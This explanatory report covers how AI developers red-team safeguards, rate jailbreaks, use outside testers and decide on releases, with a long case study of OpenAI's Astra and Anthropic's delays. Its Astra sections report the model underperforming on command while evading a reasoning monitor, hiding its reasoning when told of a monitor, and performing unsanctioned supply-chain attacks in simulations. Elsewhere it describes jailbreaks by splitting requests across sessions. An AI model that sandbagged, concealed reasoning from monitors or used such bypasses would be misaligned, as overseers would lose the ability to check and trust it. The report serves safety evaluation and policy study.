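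5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan together are sufficient, and explains why. AISI would like developers to show this explanation to outside reviewers and publish a version without the sensitive details.

The plan doesn't specify how much resistance is sufficient. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, AISI says developers need a measure of effectiveness and a threshold on it for each level of risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how much time an attacker needs. Its imagined attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts write a set of harmful requests that such a person would need answered. Red-teamers then try to get the answers from the protected model, and the developer plots the number of answers they get against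 the hours they spend. A universal jailbreak would appear on this graph as a sudden jump, because after finding it, red-teamers could get the remaining answers in almost no time.

Clymer and colleagues test account bans separately, since red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would have less time to look for jailbreaks. To see how the results combine, suppose red-teamers need two hours per answer, so 50 answers take 100 hours. If the system would have banned them after every five answers, and a second team finds that getting a new verified account takes ten hours, the nine replacement accounts bring the total to 190 hours. A novice who gives up after 100 hours would then get 25 answers instead of 50.

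The developer then estimates how likely novices are to succeed without the model, with an unprotected model and with the protected one, and how long they would keep trying. It uses these figures to estimate the added risk, which it can compare with a limit set in advance. The developer has to act before the estimate reaches that limit. Clymer and colleagues allow a month for the repair, so the estimate must stay below the limit even if the safeguards suddenly stopped working and the developer took the whole month to respond.

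This is a much better basis for a decision than a count of blocked prompts, but several of the inputs come from expert surveys. If the experts badly misjudge how long people would persist, the final number will be wrong however carefully the red-teamers worked.

Red teams also have fewer people and less time than real attackers. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends compensating for this by telling the red team exactly how the safeguards work, or by loosening the safeguards during the test. It also recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, so the two groups are less likely to share blind spots.

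### What a clean result is worth

Suppose testers attack a safeguard 60 times and never succeed. As with the replayed coding tasks, this result only sets an upper limit on the success rate. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, all 60 would fail with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The test therefore rules out a success rate above roughly 5% with 95% confidence, but a rate of 4% remains quite possible. To lower the limit to 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

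Testing a safeguard with sixty rewordings of one idea is little more informative than testing it once. Attempts by several teams using different methods are more informative than the same number of attempts by one team.

Independence matters for layered safeguards too. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 1,000 attacks leave 100 after the first layer and 10 after the second, a combined miss rate of 1%. If the attacks that fool the first layer always fool the second, all 100 get through and the second layer adds nothing. In general,

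combined miss rate = share missed by the first layer × share of those that the second also misses

Testers can collect attacks that beat the first layer and run them against the second to measure how many it also misses. If each layer misses 10% of attacks overall, multiplying the two rates suggests that 1% will get past both. But if the second layer misses half of the attacks that beat the first, the combined rate is 5%. Layers that work differently, such as Anthropic's probe and classifier, are less likely to miss the same attacks.

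### How Anthropic tested Fable 5.1

Anthropic tested the coverage of Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers by running them on examples of everything they should block, both prohibited uses and high-risk dual uses. Anthropic reports in the September system card that the classifiers "fully saturate" the test. This is good evidence that every listed category has protection. But like a saturated capability test, it can't show whether the next version is better, and it can't reveal kinds of harm that aren't on the list.

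A test using requests to find software flaws was better at distinguishing between safeguards. The safeguards on Sonnet 5, a smaller model, missed some of the requests to search compiled programs, which shows that the test can detect a failure. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer defensive requests than Fable 5, both in this test and in a sample of purely defensive work. In the purely defensive sample, it still blocked more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Anthropic took both samples from real traffic and had a language model sort them, so the results depend partly on how that model classified the requests.

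Four groups of attackers tested robustness, all by sending requests to the protected model.

| Attacker | Effort | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker, a helpful-only model | Eight runs per model, with a limit of 400 calls to the target | Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 |
| Trajectory Labs, a contractor | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak, and no complete attack from Fable 5.1 alone |
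| 10a Labs, a contractor | Over 6,700 automated and manual prompts | Nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon |
| Gray Swan's automated attacker | 24 pieces of code with known flaws, and 200 requests for information | No working attacks, but useful answers to two dual-use requests |

Anthropic's automated attacker had some of the advantages that Google DeepMind recommends. It learned when the safeguards had blocked it and could return to an earlier point to try something else. Software then checked whether it had achieved its goal, such as encrypting a victim's files in an isolated environment. Anthropic had changed the tasks since its previous report, so it reran the older models too. Otherwise, a change in the score could have come from the new tasks instead of the new safeguards.

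Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that one was ordinary repair work, which its policy allows. In the other ten, the testers obtained pieces of the work through requests that each looked harmless. Six of those sessions produced no working attack. The other four did, but only because a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could have done about as well unaided. It could have tested this by giving a weaker model the same four tasks without Fable 5.1's help, which would have shown whether the safeguards had let through any valuable help.

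These results suggest that getting serious help with cyberattacks from Fable 5.1 is hard, but they are weaker evidence about what a patient attacker could get. Seventy-four hours is under two weeks of full-time work for one person, while Clymer and colleagues' novice spends more than two weeks on an attempt. Gray Swan's attacker got nothing useful from 100 plainly harmful requests. Even if those requests were independent and typical of what criminals ask, the true success rate could be as high as 3% by the calculation above.

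Testers also need to know which safeguards are switched on. In a separate test with plainly harmful requests in seven languages, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time when accessed directly through Anthropic's API and 99.53% of the time with Claude.ai's system prompt. Both results exclude the classifiers. In a companion test, the model alone refused none of the harmless requests, but a security professional whose work triggers a classifier would still find the product restrictive.

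### Rating a jailbreak

Counting jailbreaks gives a trick that produces one rude joke the same weight as one that unlocks every kind of cyberattack. The lack of an agreed scale of severity caused trouble in June 2026. SecurityWeek reported that within days of Fable 5's launch, Anthropic was disputing a public claim that someone had jailbroken it. After learning of Amazon's findings, the US government imposed the export controls that took the model offline. Anthropic then tested several weaker models and considered the bypass minor because they could identify the same flaws.

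Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with its Project Glasswing partners. It rates each jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different tasks and targets does it work on?
- How little skill and effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker get hold of it?

The total gives a level from 0 (none) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new stays at 0, however easy or widespread it is. For other jailbreaks, Anthropic staff may raise the calculated level, for example if nobody can fix the problem soon, but they may not lower it.

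Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it then would have been serious, since Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found it. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. A jailbreak can therefore become less severe as other tools improve, even if the safeguard stays the same.

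Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Such a jailbreak would be easy to find and use, would work on almost any task, and would unlock abilities well beyond existing tools. The statement does not rule out a level 3 jailbreak or a critical one that nobody has reported. It also covers only cybersecurity, so it is not evidence about the biology safeguards.

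A technique that only a trusted researcher knows gets zero points on the question about availability, but it gets full points once someone posts it online. A developer that delays a repair because the current rating is low is therefore relying on the technique staying secret.

### What outside testers need

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators, to give companies and regulators a common way to describe that access. With "black-box" access, testers send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the classifiers turned off. With "grey-box" access, they can also see some of the model's internal signals and the classifiers' responses, and can train the model further. "White-box" access opens all of the model's internal workings to testers and lets them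 examine the classifiers directly.

Testers can search for weaknesses much more efficiently when they see the classifiers' responses, because refusals alone don't show how close an attempt came to succeeding. Testers also need information about the safeguards. The lowest level is a list of the protections in place, and higher levels add their measured error rates, cut-offs and training data.

Charnock and colleagues consider black-box access suitable for minor updates and fuller access suitable for models with large jumps in ability. Fuller access is riskier for the developer because a leak could reveal trade secrets or help attackers bypass the safeguards. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the model on their own servers, giving testers temporary accounts and logging their activity.

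Time is often the scarcest resource. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In three weeks or less, testers can usually find only obvious problems, because they can't design new methods or repeat failed tests. But a longer period may delay the release, and the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply.

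Testers also need to be able to publish results that the developer dislikes. Confidentiality agreements protect secrets but can also prevent this. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models before release, shows developers its reports in advance so they can identify confidential business information. Developers have no right to remove unfavourable findings, and SecureBio says whether any deletions materially affect its conclusions. It never accepts payment that depends on the result. It also keeps some test tasks private so it can notice if a model does suspiciously well on the ones it has shared.

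### Bounties, contractors and government institutes

A bounty pays people who report a jailbreak. It attracts many attackers with different ideas and can continue for as long as the model is on sale. But the developer may learn little about how hard the unsuccessful participants tried, so a month without reports could mean that the safeguards are strong or that participants lost interest. Participants can also keep what they find or sell it elsewhere. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers buy jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay.

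Contractors report their failures as well as their successes, so the developer can estimate how much effort it takes to break a safeguard. They can also repeat the same tasks on each new model, as two of Anthropic's contractors did. However, the developer pays them and often decides what they work on. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum contributing first. The money would still come from the industry, but an evaluator would depend less on pleasing any one company.

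The UK government argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that only governments can test for dangers to national security, because the tests require very sensitive information. This secrecy limits what the public can check. According to techUK (2024), a trade association, when the British institute began testing, it planned to keep its methods confidential and publish only selected results, and it did not intend to certify models as safe.

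Government testers can also cause incidents. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents with internet access had acted against real people during one of its hacking tests. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, as it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Developers therefore have reason to ask how securely an outside tester works, although their own tests can also cause incidents, as OpenAI's did when it led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

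A developer gets the most from using all three. Before release, contractors can measure how much effort it takes to break the safeguards, and government specialists can test for dangers that others can't safely study. After release, a bounty gives people a reason to keep looking for weaknesses.

### Developers as their own judges

At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Anthropic's cyber tests are an example, because Anthropic wrote the categories that define coverage, the policy that defines a break and the scale that defines severity, and it can change all three. In June it trained a classifier to stop the Amazon technique, which had led Fable 5 to identify software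 flaws. By September its policy allowed anyone to look for flaws in source code, so some of June's bypasses might now count as normal use. Anthropic had a good reason for the change, since other models could find the same flaws, but an outsider comparing the two sets of results could easily mistake the looser policy for a stronger safeguard.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that the companies' standards matter more as lawmakers come to rely on them. For biology, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between companies. It recommends shared benchmarks, published false positive rates, and separate results for each version of a product, because one model may have different safeguards on different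 platforms.

The risk of helping attackers is a strong reason for developers to withhold successful prompts and the exact cut-offs of a classifier, but a weak reason to withhold the number of attempts, the hours spent or the share of harmless requests blocked. The Canadian AI Safety Institute similarly wants evaluators to explain their purpose and methods as openly as possible but withhold dangerous data and details of jailbreaks. The AI Security Institute summarises this policy as "selective disclosure". Anthropic's September card only partly meets this standard, since it gives the hours for Trajectory Labs but not for 10a Labs or Gray Swan.

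Giving outsiders access before release answers more of the criticism. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, accepts in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outsiders can confirm a company's claims and bring independent methods, though it recommends such assessments only "where appropriate". After the June dispute, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. The company also reported that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. That opinion carries weight, but the public has it through Anthropic's account. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* also warns that early access to Mythos Preview worked only because one company chose to act responsibly, with no lasting system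 behind it.

Independent reports are easier to trust when they include bad news. AISI tested Astra before release with its cyber classifiers off. Its report, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), found that the model carried out such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. That test covered the model's behaviour, but safeguard results can be published just as openly. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that, under identical conditions, the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. The public could not have got this comparison from four companies each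 testing its own models by its own standards.

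## Deciding whether to release, restrict or delay a model

After testing, someone has to decide whether to release the model to everyone, restrict some of its abilities to certain users, or hold it back. Some risk always remains, but delay means the company loses revenue and people go without a useful tool.

At OpenAI, staff gather the evidence about a model's safeguards in an internal Safeguards Report. For GPT-6 Astra, the Safety Advisory Group used this report to make a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then decided the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. Under the 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, the board can reverse such a decision. OpenAI published a summary of the report that left out details that might help attackers. It did not disclose what the group had recommended or whether anyone had objected.

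The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For Astra, this meant stopping malicious users from attacking well-protected critical systems, and quickly detecting and containing any harmful action the model took on its own. OpenAI considered scenarios such as a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems, and a break-in at major financial institutions that cost billions of dollars. It did not publish the highest probability of such an event that it would accept, so two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to release the model.

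### Pausing work on Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. It isolated and monitored the model, encrypted its weights, arranged for government agencies and safety organisations to test it, and prepared security advice for outside testers. It also told the US government that it planned to delay the release. A White House official said it had done so "voluntarily", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

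By then OpenAI had restricted other work because of the Hugging Face incident. Right after the breach, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work before allowing that work to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. This was the first time the company had paused any development for safety reasons, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

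It is hard to tell how much of this delay came from OpenAI's rules and how much from the breach. Fortune notes that the *Preparedness Framework* committed the company to a pause at the Critical level. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but on 1 September it described the two-week pause as following the incident. If the breach was the main reason, the pause is weaker evidence that the framework works.

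The pause was also only partial, as eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued under stricter controls. The largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra, stayed on hold until 28 August, and some small experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

OpenAI built a new monitoring system for the work that resumed. It checks the model's activity in stages, as Anthropic's newer classifiers do. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work itself.

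### The evidence that Astra was Critical

One of OpenAI's tests was ExploitBench, a public collection of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a short description and the official fix, and must build a working attack. It can earn partial credit for 16 signs of progress, or full credit if any of five attempts lets it run its own code on the target. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried.

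OpenAI worried that some of the answers had leaked into the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it had memorized. This matters because the Critical threshold concerns attacks on unknown flaws, which a model can't have memorized.

The company therefore rebuilt the test with 20 serious V8 flaws made public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra gained control of the target much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and with far fewer output tokens. It also found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an attack. Twenty flaws in one piece of software is a small test, but Astra can't have learned the two unreported flaws from published reports.

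OpenAI's experts then gave Astra a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and asked it to break into each. Astra could search the web and run up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had escaped the browser's protective sandbox and could run commands on the computer. The experts realised that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public one and asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

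An outside security company, Irregular, got less alarming results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found serious new flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but it never broke into a fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular tested the model without access to the public internet, which may explain part of the difference in results.

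OpenAI treated Astra as Critical, which committed it to stronger safeguards, even though the test results left room to argue otherwise. A model can reach the Critical level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many" well-protected systems without human intervention. OpenAI's experts had tested Astra on only two such systems, and they had to tell it that its first browser attack wasn't enough. A company looking for an excuse could have argued from this that the model fell short.

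### Preparing Astra for release

OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks better. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. The comparison somewhat favours Astra because OpenAI's attacker models wrote these prompts to beat earlier models. However, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so Astra had learned more than how to recognise one attacker's methods. The test also covered only the model, and classifiers in the finished product could stop the remaining 8.5%.

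OpenAI's red-teamers attacked the whole system too. They could read the model's private reasoning and the rules its safeguards followed, which ordinary attackers can't do. Part of this work would have taken a single standard AI chip about 200,000 hours, or nearly 23 years. It uncovered new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks, and OpenAI added protections against those jailbreaks. Four outside companies then found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

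OpenAI set a stricter limit for accounts that seem risky, so Astra refuses most of their dual-use security requests that it would normally accept. The company also monitors more of these users' activity for misuse.

Restricting access had the largest measured effect. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept attack, which security teams use to confirm that a flaw is real, in its standard form and 92% for vetted defenders with Daybreak Blue access. OpenAI at first offered the advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers. It acknowledged that this would prevent some legitimate defensive work by agencies and businesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

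OpenAI also extended its internal monitoring for unauthorised actions to customers. A system of classifiers reads Astra's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a conversation if it detects signs of serious misbehaviour. It runs alongside the agent, so some harm may occur before it intervenes. For certain requests made through other companies' software, it can send a warning but can't stop the agent.

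### The release and its remaining risks

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning and two days after it confirmed that the model was Critical. The company admitted in its *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day as the release, that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Much of OpenAI's monitoring relies on the model's written reasoning, so a model that can control what it writes there could leave out its real intentions. Astra is much better at this kind of control than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI told models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was around 1,000 tokens long, Astra obeyed 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%.

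To test whether Astra could hide misbehaviour, OpenAI then told it to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform in secret.

This weakness affects the evidence for other release decisions. Astra reached the highest level for cyber, so underperformance can't have lowered that rating. But OpenAI also judged that Astra was below its Critical threshold for biology and its High threshold for AI research, and low scores support those judgments only if Astra performed as well as it could. OpenAI has no evidence that Astra underperformed without being told to.

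Another test suggests that Astra sometimes hides its reasoning without such instructions. OpenAI told it to attack a decoy and mentioned that a monitor could see its reasoning but not its actions. Astra then wrote out much less of its reasoning, and the monitor missed some attacks, though it had caught all of them when Astra hadn't been told about it. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every attack.

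Astra couldn't secretly solve maths problems that required long written reasoning, so the danger may mostly involve harmful tasks that are simple enough to do without it. But the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra could do more without written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. It could solve maths problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for Sol. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, and it ran out of time to test whether Astra could evade monitors while working as an agent.

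OpenAI released the model anyway, mainly because Astra respected security and safety restrictions more often than its predecessor did. A better-behaved model can be safer overall even if it is harder to monitor. However, the monitor that compared the two models on replayed coding tasks may have missed some of Astra's misbehaviour. OpenAI says it won't accept further losses of monitoring beyond a certain limit, which it hasn't specified, unless it has new ways to show that a model is well aligned.

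The decision to launch Astra is easier to defend on misuse than on monitoring. Most users can't reach the model's most dangerous cyber abilities, and OpenAI had worked hard to attack its own safeguards. But restricting access does little about an agent that exceeds its authority while working for an honest customer. The institute had not finished its tests relevant to that risk, and waiting for them would have been a good reason to delay the launch a little longer.

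### Anthropic's delays

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed several delays at his company. They affected different models at different stages.

| What Anthropic delayed | Why | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| The general release of new frontier models | Its misuse classifiers weren't good enough for more capable models | Until the classifiers improve |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | It wanted more testing and stronger monitoring and controls | Amodei gave no date |
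| The pretraining of its next model | It wanted to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment | January 2027 at the earliest |

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for a future model by six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text and other data. Anthropic also paused the release of new models it had planned to launch, and that pause has no fixed length. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) confuses these two decisions when it begins by describing a six-week delay to a model's public release.

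The reasons also differ. Releasing a model with weak classifiers would let the public misuse it, whereas a more capable model trained under weak security would be worth stealing even if Anthropic never released it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the training delay. Anthropic therefore seems to have acted on a judgement about future risk, while OpenAI's August pause followed a breach.

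Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay may do little to slow AI progress overall. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

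Both claims can be true, because a six-week delay could erase a large part of Anthropic's lead over a rival while giving the rest of the world almost no extra time to prepare. The estimate also leaves out the delay's main purpose. If Anthropic uses the time to make its next model much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without it.

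Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains each new frontier model before using that model for research into making later models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. This shorter wait could achieve more than the six-week delay because it would apply to every new model and interrupt the process by which AI speeds up its own development.

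The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks even this is far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares the company to a driver in thick fog near a cliff who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour instead of stopping.

### Whether companies should decide for themselves

OpenAI argues that its process works. It published its framework in December 2023, well before any of its models had the abilities the framework covers, and says it used the same approach in 2025 when its models came close to the High threshold for biology. The strongest evidence for this view is that the company acted against its immediate interests by stopping profitable work, paying for expensive monitoring and giving Astra a rating it could plausibly have avoided. Amodei makes a similar argument for Anthropic, which he says has accepted "costly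 delays". He hopes careful companies can attract staff and customers, and so push their rivals to copy them.

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. It reports that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep such models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Employees who understood the consequences of a release feared that executives would put profit before safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may hold models back even when doing so hurts the company.

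Anonymous sources who agree to speak to a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues, but a much larger group has made a related complaint in public. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Anthropic had made a similar argument when it dropped its pledge to pause. The employees did not accuse any executive of ignoring a danger, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research.

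*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warns that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't. He considers even the best current practice "woefully inadequate", so he thinks a race to match it wouldn't be enough.

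The companies' delays show that they will accept some financial loss for safety, but not that they would accept a much larger one. OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks for most of the affected training, and Astra still came out within a month of the first warning. A harder test would be a finished model that the company could sell but might never be able to make safe. Outsiders could judge the process better if OpenAI published its advisory group's recommendations and reported whenever its leadership overruled them.

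Amodei wants the government to be able to block both the release of a model and its internal training or use. He proposes a clear administrative procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, and suggests giving the job to a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Companies would also have to accept mandatory outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has already begun giving such access to METR, SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture.

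Lifland supports giving the government this power, though he expects problems. The science of risk assessment is too immature to prevent disputes, but he would still rather have officials make these decisions than have companies judge their own products. Mowshowitz and Amodei want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and people to keep the right to sue over harm. Mowshowitz doesn't think lawsuits are enough on their own, because they don't give companies the right incentives.

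Supporters of public control disagree about what the government should limit. Amodei prefers that it block models until their protections catch up, since this rewards companies for making safer models. But officials would have to judge each model's safety with the same incomplete tests that companies use now. Lifland and his colleagues favour a cap on the computing power that companies can use for AI research. Officials could apply a cap without knowing whether a particular model was safe, but it would slow careful and careless companies alike.

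A regulator would have faced the same conflicting evidence about Astra as OpenAI did, and might also have approved the release. But it would not have lost sales by waiting, and it could have required OpenAI to let the AI Security Institute finish its tests. It would have had no power over developers in other countries, however. Lifland believes making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

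## Finding and closing gaps after release

If 100 testers each send a model 1,000 requests, they see 100,000 answers. A product that handles ten million requests a day passes that number in under 15 minutes, and a failure that happens once in a million requests will happen about ten times a day. Users also connect the model to tools the testers didn't have and let it work for longer. Attackers share jailbreaks, so one that took a skilled person weeks to find can reach thousands of people overnight.

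Even a small release can reveal gaps. OpenAI built an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. During limited internal use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from this behaviour, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring. Pausing access is much harder once customers depend on a model.

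### Where findings come from

Some findings come from investigations of misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a team that follows up leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. The team works out what the user was doing and, if it can, who they are, then bans the accounts and uses the findings to improve the safeguards.

Users' complaints show which harmless requests a safeguard is blocking. Outside researchers report jailbreaks, sometimes for a bounty. Anthropic uses its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* to find universal jailbreaks in released models and to test whether its monitoring detects the attacks. If a participant succeeds and the monitoring misses it, Anthropic has to close gaps in both its safeguards and its monitoring.

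### What misuse investigations have changed

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the increase. The team included only accounts it knew enough about, so these figures don't describe all misuse.

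The number of attack techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk. The median account used 16. The highest-risk group, which ran a spying campaign that Anthropic stopped in 2025, used 30, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. The group was more dangerous because it had built software that let Claude carry out many stages of an attack by itself. Anthropic has since expanded its classifiers and probes to cover the techniques most associated with high risk scores, and is developing ways to detect attacks that an AI agent directs.

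Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group had one copy of Claude write code, another do research and a third review the code. Safeguards blocked many requests, but the group hid its purpose and split the work across sessions. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

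Anthropic banned the accounts and used this and five other weapons cases to improve its safeguards. It also launched new classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. By then the Yemeni group had built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

A biology case led to a different conclusion. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave researchers access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days, and later changed the platform so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. After this and four similar cases, Anthropic concluded that classifiers alone can't separate helpful from harmful work at this level, and that it should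 offer its strongest biology abilities only through trusted access.

Anthropic doesn't claim that these scientists meant any harm. Outsiders can't check its reading of the cases, because it withheld the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents. Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. That is encouraging, but Fable 5 was available to the public for only about nine weeks of the period.

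### What 30 days of traffic can reveal

Some business customers used to have "zero data retention", meaning Anthropic didn't keep their conversations. Anthropic finished an internal report in March 2026 on how storing more data could improve its safeguards. The company's 30-day retention rule for its strongest models took effect on 9 June.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. Each message may look odd but harmless, but the attack is obvious when they are viewed together. Similarly, Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that requests from a thief using stolen passwords or access keys can look ordinary one at a time.

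An attacker can still avoid detection by spacing out requests. If the monitoring raises an alarm only after it connects ten requests, someone who sends one every four days won't trigger it, because no more than eight are ever stored at once. Anthropic can keep flagged conversations longer, but that helps only if one of the requests looks suspicious by itself.

Keeping conversations creates a store of confidential material that someone could steal or a court could demand. By default no employee can read it, and only a small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags it. Many banks, law firms and healthcare companies still found this unacceptable because they must follow strict rules about who may see certain documents.

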